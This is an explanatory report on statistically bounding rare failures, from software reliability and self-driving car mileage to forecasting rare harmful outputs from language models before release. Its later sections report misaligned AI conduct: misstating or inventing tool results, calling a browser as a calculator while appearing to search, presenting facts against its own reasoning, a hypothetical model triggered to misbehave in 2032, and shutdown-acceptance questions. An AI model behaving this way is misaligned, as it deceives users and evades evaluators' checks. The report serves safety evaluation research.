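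Engineers can use a reliability growth model to project how the failure rate will fall as programmers find and fix bugs, but reaching the required rate can still take impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program. Its failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

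Testing finds the common faults first, so the remaining ones take ever longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which most reliability growth models ignore.

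Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that handles one input a day and needs a tenth of a second per test would take 1.3 years of testing to reach its first expected failure, instead of a million. A tumour classifier has some of this advantage, because it can process archived slides faster than a hospital produces new ones. The number of slides pathologists have labelled then limits how much testing is possible.

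Combining several programs improves reliability less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. But Littlewood and Strigini report that combining separately written programs improved reliability much less than this in experiments, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Pan and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together, so a company that uses one copy of a model to check another should not multiply their failure rates.

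### An even chance of the same again

Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion with a different method, Bayesian inference, which expresses an assessor's beliefs about the unknown failure rate as probabilities. Those probabilities are called the prior before the test and the posterior after it.

Suppose the assessor has almost no prior knowledge and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for another t hours without failing. Averaging over the posterior gives:

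probability of t more failure-free hours = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, but only a 9% chance of ten thousand more. The assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also asked what an assessor would need to believe before testing to support a stronger claim. In their example, the system must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, judged after a thousand hours of failure-free testing. One prior that meets this requirement already gives the system a 46% chance before the test, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

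A developer's track record provides only limited evidence that its next system will be adequate. If a development method has produced n adequate systems in n attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next system will be inadequate. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

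Other writers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting fixed limits on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two reject this reading because the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the scoring software recognises every failure.

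### From 275 million miles to late 2026

Self-driving cars provide the best-known use of the rule. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

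Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If they cause 20% fewer deaths, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles, as Zhao and colleagues report. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. They drove about 50 million of those miles from April through June. At that pace, the total would have passed 275 million in July and would reach about 350 million by early December.

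This mileage still doesn't establish the claim about deaths, because the calculation assumes that there were none. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo's software may not have been at fault, but the human figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and any others would raise it further. The human figure also covers all kinds of roads nationwide, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets in five urban areas. Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

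Injury crashes are common enough to support a claim. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives rates of 0.42 per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. The published rates, reductions and differences imply roughly these totals:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

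If we treat the human figures as exact, the true reduction in injury crashes could be between about 79% and 85%, allowing for chance. The more serious category had only three crashes, but even at the upper confidence bound of 7.8, the reduction is at least 87%.

The human benchmark, which Waymo calculated itself, is the larger source of uncertainty. Waymo raised the number of human injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police, using a correction that Clubic puts at 32%. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Auto.cz notes that the comparison can't account for every difference, such as the time of day, and that it almost never snows in these areas.

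An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, supports the main finding on a smaller sample. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million autonomous miles. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower. But Clubic reports that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

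Some critics object to comparing robotaxis with average human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) describes their argument that the average includes distracted people and people in old cars, so the results may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with that feature. A city can reasonably use the average driver if it wants to know whether robotaxis cause fewer injuries than the traffic they replace.

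### Adding prior evidence without adding optimism

Test miles are rarely the only evidence. A self-driving car might have a simple backup system that can stop it safely, and engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. A Bayesian assessor can give credit for this evidence, but ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates. Assessors rarely have evidence that detailed, so they often pick a convenient mathematical curve. When the data contain few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the result.

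Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only part of a prior. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with an assessor who wants to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. The claimed bound, p, is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before any road test, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets an engineering goal, ε, of one-hundredth of the human rate. The assessor does not specify how the remaining 10% is spread over higher rates.

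Many complete priors fit this belief. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after a clean test:

- The 90% all goes at exactly ε. Of the rates that meet the goal, this is the one most likely to have produced a death by now, so a clean record favours it least.
- The other 10% all goes just above p. Anything below p would count in favour of the claim, and a much higher rate would soon become implausible as the clean miles accumulated.

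The assessor then updates this worst prior with n miles driven without a death. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, here 0.9, the result is:

confidence in the claim = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = [ln(19) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

With prior confidence θ = 0.9, the numerator is 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.75 and the required failure-free distance is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The table shows the results for other levels of prior confidence.

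| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

By Zhao and colleagues' formula, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the worst prior puts the favourable 90% at the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, which they set at one death in 10^15 miles. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so one death is strong evidence against the favourable belief. The choice of lowest rate has no effect if there are no deaths, but it matters after one. Setting it at one in 10^12 miles would reduce the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles.

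Many people distrust this approach because an assessor who starts with enough confidence needs no test at all, as the last row of the table shows. A company could simply assert a strong prior. Also, 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a bolder claim than the one it helps to prove.

Defenders reply that test results alone can't give the probability that a system is safe, so an assessor who wants one has to start from some belief. The usual alternatives make that belief harder to see. For example, treating every failure rate as equally likely gives practically the same 275 million miles as RAND's calculation, but few people would defend it as a description of what engineers know about a car. Conservative inference requires the assessor to state one number, which others can challenge, and makes no other optimistic assumptions. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing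 that number on what fraction of similar systems that passed the same verification later proved free of safety faults.

The reply has merit, but a regulator still has to judge the prior. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. The method also limits how strict a claim can be. In the example, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates.

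A prior that is cautious for one claim can be optimistic for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The worst prior for "the failure rate is below p" differs from the worst prior for "the next thousand uses will succeed", so an assessor who changes the claim has to find the worst prior again.

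### Tests that count for less than they seem

All these calculations assume independent tests. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each and never fails. Counting these as 500 tests gives a bound of 0.6%. But if the agent always does the same thing on a given task, repeating the task adds no information, and the bound for new tasks is 3%. If an agent always fails on 2% of possible tasks, there is a 13% chance that a sample of 100 tasks includes none of them, no matter how many times each task is repeated. With 500 different tasks, that chance would be 0.004%.

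Most agents fall between these extremes. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between runs of the same task. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs count as about 167 independent tests, which gives a bound of 1.8%. Adding tasks therefore usually supports a claim about new tasks better than adding repeats does.

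Even a slight doubt about independence can matter in a long test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative inference to cases in which one result may influence the next. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. The assessor also thinks there is a 1% chance that results are positively correlated. In the worst case, the correlation is perfect, so a system that passes its first test passes all the others whatever its true failure rate. Their method then gives these results:

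| Tests without a failure | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 50,000 | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 34% |

Confidence falls because the failure-free record becomes implausible. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about five times in 500,000 tests. A clean record would more plausibly mean that the test cases were too easy or that the scoring software missed failures. A few isolated failures can restore confidence, since they show that the test can detect them.

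Confidence falls to 34% partly because the worst-case assumption ignores the possibility that the system is far better than its goal. If the assessor has some prior confidence that the software contains no faults, more failure-free tests never reduce overall confidence, though it may level off. With 70% prior confidence that there are no faults and a 5% chance of correlation, for example, overall confidence can't rise above about 93%. To exceed that limit, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a check that the scoring software catches deliberately planted faults.

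After n tests with no detected failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n. If the scorer detects only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3/(n × d). With 300 tests and a scorer that catches half of all failures, the bound is 2% instead of 1%. The same correction applies when a language model judges agents' conduct.

Records can also lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. The paper shows that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Some failures are also hard to identify. If the monitor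 brakes and nothing happens, someone has to use simulation to judge whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

Each kind of input must also appear about as often in testing as in real use. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to calculate the failure rate in one environment from the rate in another. A million easy requests to a chatbot therefore provide little evidence about how it handles difficult ones.

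### Miles, passengers and disengagements

Exposure can mislead even when a company records it accurately. Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Empty miles therefore lower Waymo's injuries per mile without any improvement in its driving. They can't explain the whole difference from human drivers, since Infobae also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, who are at risk whether or not the car is empty. Passenger injuries per passenger mile would be a better measure for someone deciding whether to take a ride.

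Disengagements, the exits from autonomous mode that companies must report in California, are far more common than crashes, which makes them an appealing measure of progress. Pan and colleagues also used the two years of reports described in the first section to estimate a trend in each company's monthly disengagements per mile.

| Company | Estimated change per month | Standard error, allowing for extra variation | Variation relative to independent events |
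|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 1.6 points | 2.03 |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.2 points | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 4.2 points | 2.99 |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 2.3 points | 1.12 |

(The standard errors apply to the logarithm of the rate, which is nearly the same as a percentage for small changes.)

If disengagements were independent events, the last column would be close to 1. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much around the trend as independent events would. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may have clustered in certain months, or that the company changed its routes or its mix of vehicles. Assuming independence, the standard error for Waymo's trend is 1.1 points, which gives weak evidence of a decline. Allowing for the extra variation multiplies the standard error by √2.03, to 1.6 points, and the trend is no longer distinguishable from zero. Over the two years, the data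 are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 27%. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain statistically significant after the same correction.

Even a clear decline in disengagements would not show that the cars had become safer. Zhao and colleagues point out that as the car improves, the human driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements can fall while some dangers go unnoticed. A company that knows regulators are watching the number also has an incentive to reduce it without making the car safer. The latest software update could also have made the car worse, which would not appear in the long-term trend until the next failure. Disengagement counts are still useful for planning tests and finding faults.

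### Staged release

If nobody can run enough tests before release, a company can release the system in stages and treat each stage as evidence for the next. Under the formula for an assessor with no prior knowledge, the next stage has a 95% chance of no failure only if it adds at most a nineteenth of the use so far. Multiplying the total use by ten would take about 45 such stages, and the chance of getting through all of them without a failure is only 10%, the same as in one big release. But with stages, the company can stop expanding after a failure, while fewer people are using the system.

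With justified prior confidence, the stages can grow faster. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's serious failures are too rare to matter over the period in question. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 formula gives the lowest chance compatible with this belief that the next 1,000 uses will be free of serious failures:

| Uses so far without a serious failure | Minimum chance that the next 1,000 are also free of them |
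|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% |

Bishop and colleagues developed this idea for self-driving cars and called it "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe it, the company calculates a minimum chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period and uses it to decide how far to expand. Early stages expose few people while confidence is low, and safe operation then supports predictions over longer periods.

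The approach suits a chatbot or a refund agent better than a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster. If the prior confidence of 90% was unjustified, the first stage could be much riskier than the table suggests. The company also needs to detect failures quickly, since it would otherwise mistake undetected failures for failure-free operation and see a reason to expand.

### What earlier evidence is worth after a software change

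The calculations so far assume that the system stays the same, but developers typically update self-driving cars while testing them. Waymo's total goes back to 2019, so it almost certainly combines many versions. A failure makes an update more likely, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the data on earlier deaths obsolete.

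Discarding all the earlier miles would be wasteful if the new version is very similar to the old one. Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much an assessor can safely count those miles as evidence for the new version. They assume that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to support the claim in the earlier example. The assessor then states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one.

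| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles of testing. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, because the assessor was directly 90% confident that the old version met the engineering goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. If the backup system is unchanged and engineers have verified that it still works with the new software, they may be able to justify the direct belief again. That would bring the requirement back to 69 million miles or less.

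The same calculation applies to AI products, whose developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. Most of the confidence in each release then has to come from evidence that it is no worse than the last, such as the results of rerunning every past failure and a large set of representative tasks on both versions. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that such a comparison is easier to trust when the changes are small and made to separate components, but replacing a language model is a large change.

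## Forecasting failures after release from tests before it

A language model can pass every test and still fail after release because it then receives far more requests. If it handles 1,000 test requests without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3%, which would allow 300,000 failures in 100 million requests. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to forecast such failures rather than only bound their rate. The Anthropic method measures how close each test request came to causing a failure, then extrapolates to larger numbers of requests. The OpenAI method replays past conversations through a new model before its release.

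### Near misses as data

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test takes one answer per query and records whether it passes. Two queries that both pass may have elicitation probabilities of one in ten and one in a billion, and the paper's forecasting method uses this difference. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, that looks useless after thousands of attempts but works after a million.

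Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had worked on a narrower version of the problem. They used small models that always chose the most likely next word, and estimated how often inputs from a precisely defined distribution would lead to a particular output. Jones and colleagues extended the idea to commercial models and broader kinds of behaviour. They forecast three quantities:

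- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once.

The risk across many queries can be high even when each query looks safe. If 10,000 queries each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

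### The straight line

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest elicitation probability and Q(100) is roughly the tenth highest. The tester wants to estimate Q(100,000) without running 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

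The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a score above x is:

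S(x) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β)

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β its spread. For high scores, ε is tiny, so 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

With a = −1/β and b = μ/β, this is ln S = aψ + b. By definition, one query in n exceeds the score that corresponds to Q(n), so S = 1/n at that score and:

−ln n = aψ + b, so ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

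The paper's equation 5 has ln n − b where it should have ln n + b. This is probably a typing error, because the forecasts would otherwise have been very inaccurate, but anyone who copies the formula needs to correct it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.01. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. For 100 queries, the corrected formula returns 0.001, as it should, while the printed formula returns 0.97.

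The forecast is quick to make by hand because −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this example it falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two thirds as large, so the next values are 3.07 and 2.05.

| Queries | −ln of the worst probability | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 0.046 |
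| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 0.13 |

Someone who continued the tenfold rise from 0.001 to 0.01 would forecast 0.1 and then 1, which means certain failure. One can also read the line in the other direction, from probability to number of queries, to forecast behaviour frequency. The line reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at about 47 million queries, so roughly one query in 47 million should cause a failure at least half the time.

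Small differences in the test change the forecast a lot. If the worst query in 1,000 had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.29 instead of 0.13. At 0.005, the forecast would be 0.04. Jones and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the line to the ten highest scores instead of two, but they acknowledge that the forecast still depends on which queries happened to be in the test.

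The assumption of a Gumbel distribution is also unproven. The researchers argue for it by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They reason that drawing more queries resembles searching harder for a bad one. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how well it has worked.

### How accurate the forecasts were

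In the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four Claude models were to answer each query with one specific sentence of harmful information. They could read this probability from each model's calculations without generating thousands of answers. They then made forecasts from only 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the true results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

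The method's forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, this fell to 72%. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. An error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 means a factor of 100.

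| Quantity forecast | Extrapolating from the highest scores | Fitting all the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Extrapolating from the highest scores is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. For the 72% figure to hold as well, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error in probability was below 0.02. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 1,000, which might not change a decision about a small release but would change one about a release that handles a billion queries.

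An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

A single sentence poorly represents harmful help in general, because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, generating 100 to 500 answers to each query and checking them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, though the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method forecast this 75% of the time. A company relying on the test results alone would have missed all of these cases.

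The third set of experiments involved ordinary use rather than attempted misuse. The researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 sets of instructions that gave an AI assistant different jobs and personalities. Under each set, they asked the assistant multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice on a single question had an average error of 0.06. However, the forecasts largely lost their advantage over the bell-curve method when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. A model's quiz answers may also differ from what it does with real tools.

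All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest getting representative queries from past conversations or a small trial release, but they warn that attackers adapt to a new model and that users find new uses for it. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No test query from 2026 would come close to triggering the failure, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A popular chatbot answers billions of queries, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues that far.

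### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

The method needs the elicitation probability of each test query, and measuring a small one by sampling answers directly takes many attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that 500 attempts will include none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gets a usable estimate from 500 answers with importance sampling, an old technique for rare events.

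The researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collect answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If the unsafe version gives 500 answers, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate of 0.01%.

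In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate. The unsafe version might also rarely give the kind of harmful answer the original gives. Angell and colleagues reduce both problems by keeping the unsafe version close to the original, for example by using it only for the first few words of each answer. On five openly available models, their estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison left out queries for which brute force had found no harmful answers, so it is weak evidence about the rarest failures. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report that blending another small model with a variant that had less safety training gave a similar reduction.

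The brute-force results show that a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely words. When it answered each query 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

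Wording also had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. So even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of harmful answers on that topic.

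The researchers then used estimates for 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split meant that most queries in it had other versions in the first group. The method needs access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers don't, and an AI judge that can recognise the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues have not yet tried it on models that reason at length before answering or on conversations with several turns.

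### Replaying past conversations

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when the number of queries grows but their nature stays the same. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, deals with a different weakness of ordinary tests, which is that the queries are often unlike those of real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

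1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have an AI grader with fixed instructions look for each known type. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
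5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly, and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

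Williams and colleagues tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, of which 11 were harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were misaligned conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, and was available for only nine of the harmful content types. The second assumed that each type would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

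### Where the simulation did well

The researchers looked at 13 cases in which a type of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties involving extremist content, for which every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts. In the other ten cases, the simulation's lead was much smaller, with nine correct predictions compared with seven for the prompts.

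The ties still show a weakness of the older test, since a set of prompts that never causes a failure can't detect a change. When the researchers also included small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The simulation also forecast rates, which tests on difficult prompts can't do without further calculation. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 7.

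### Where it failed

These figures are less impressive when compared with a forecast that assumes the previous model's rates won't change. Some types of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate highly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both.

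In the formal comparison, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues conclude that the data don't support their main hypothesis. The table shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
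| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row shows the largest error. The simulation predicted that this behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, would nearly disappear, but its rate more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate. The simulation predicted the threefold increase in misstated tool results almost exactly, whereas assuming no change would have missed it.

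OpenAI argues that large changes matter most, and the simulation did better on those. It beat the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. The argument is reasonable, but the assumption of no change is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed, and before release a developer has only forecasts of which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight had the right direction.

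Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse and a mistyped rate, both of which had favoured the simulation. The table shows how many types the simulation forecast better than each alternative. It also gives the p-value, which is the probability of an average result at least this good if neither method were better.

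| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after release, results unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, results seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The only forecasts the team made before release did not significantly beat either alternative. The improved version did better against the difficult prompts, but the corrections weakened that result. The team deserves credit for reporting all three versions, since the middle row alone would have looked much stronger.

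### Tracing the errors

A forecast can be wrong because users behave differently with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. After the release, Williams and colleagues made two more comparisons to separate these causes.

The researchers first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the environment. They then compared two simulations of GPT-5.4 in the same environment, one with GPT-5.2's conversations and one with GPT-5.4's, so any difference had to come from the conversations.

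The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main fault was that the software generating replies differed from the real product's, and they have since changed it. OpenAI calls this good news because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users. That seems right when one chatbot replaces a similar one. However, the conversations might matter much more after a bigger change, such as a model that can do a new kind of work, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming otherwise.

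For AI agents, the environment is harder to reproduce. An agent may call its tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites it works with may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. In a trial with about 120,000 tasks from its own staff, it gave this simulator the original tool results, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to some services. When a detector had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra information, the detector chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

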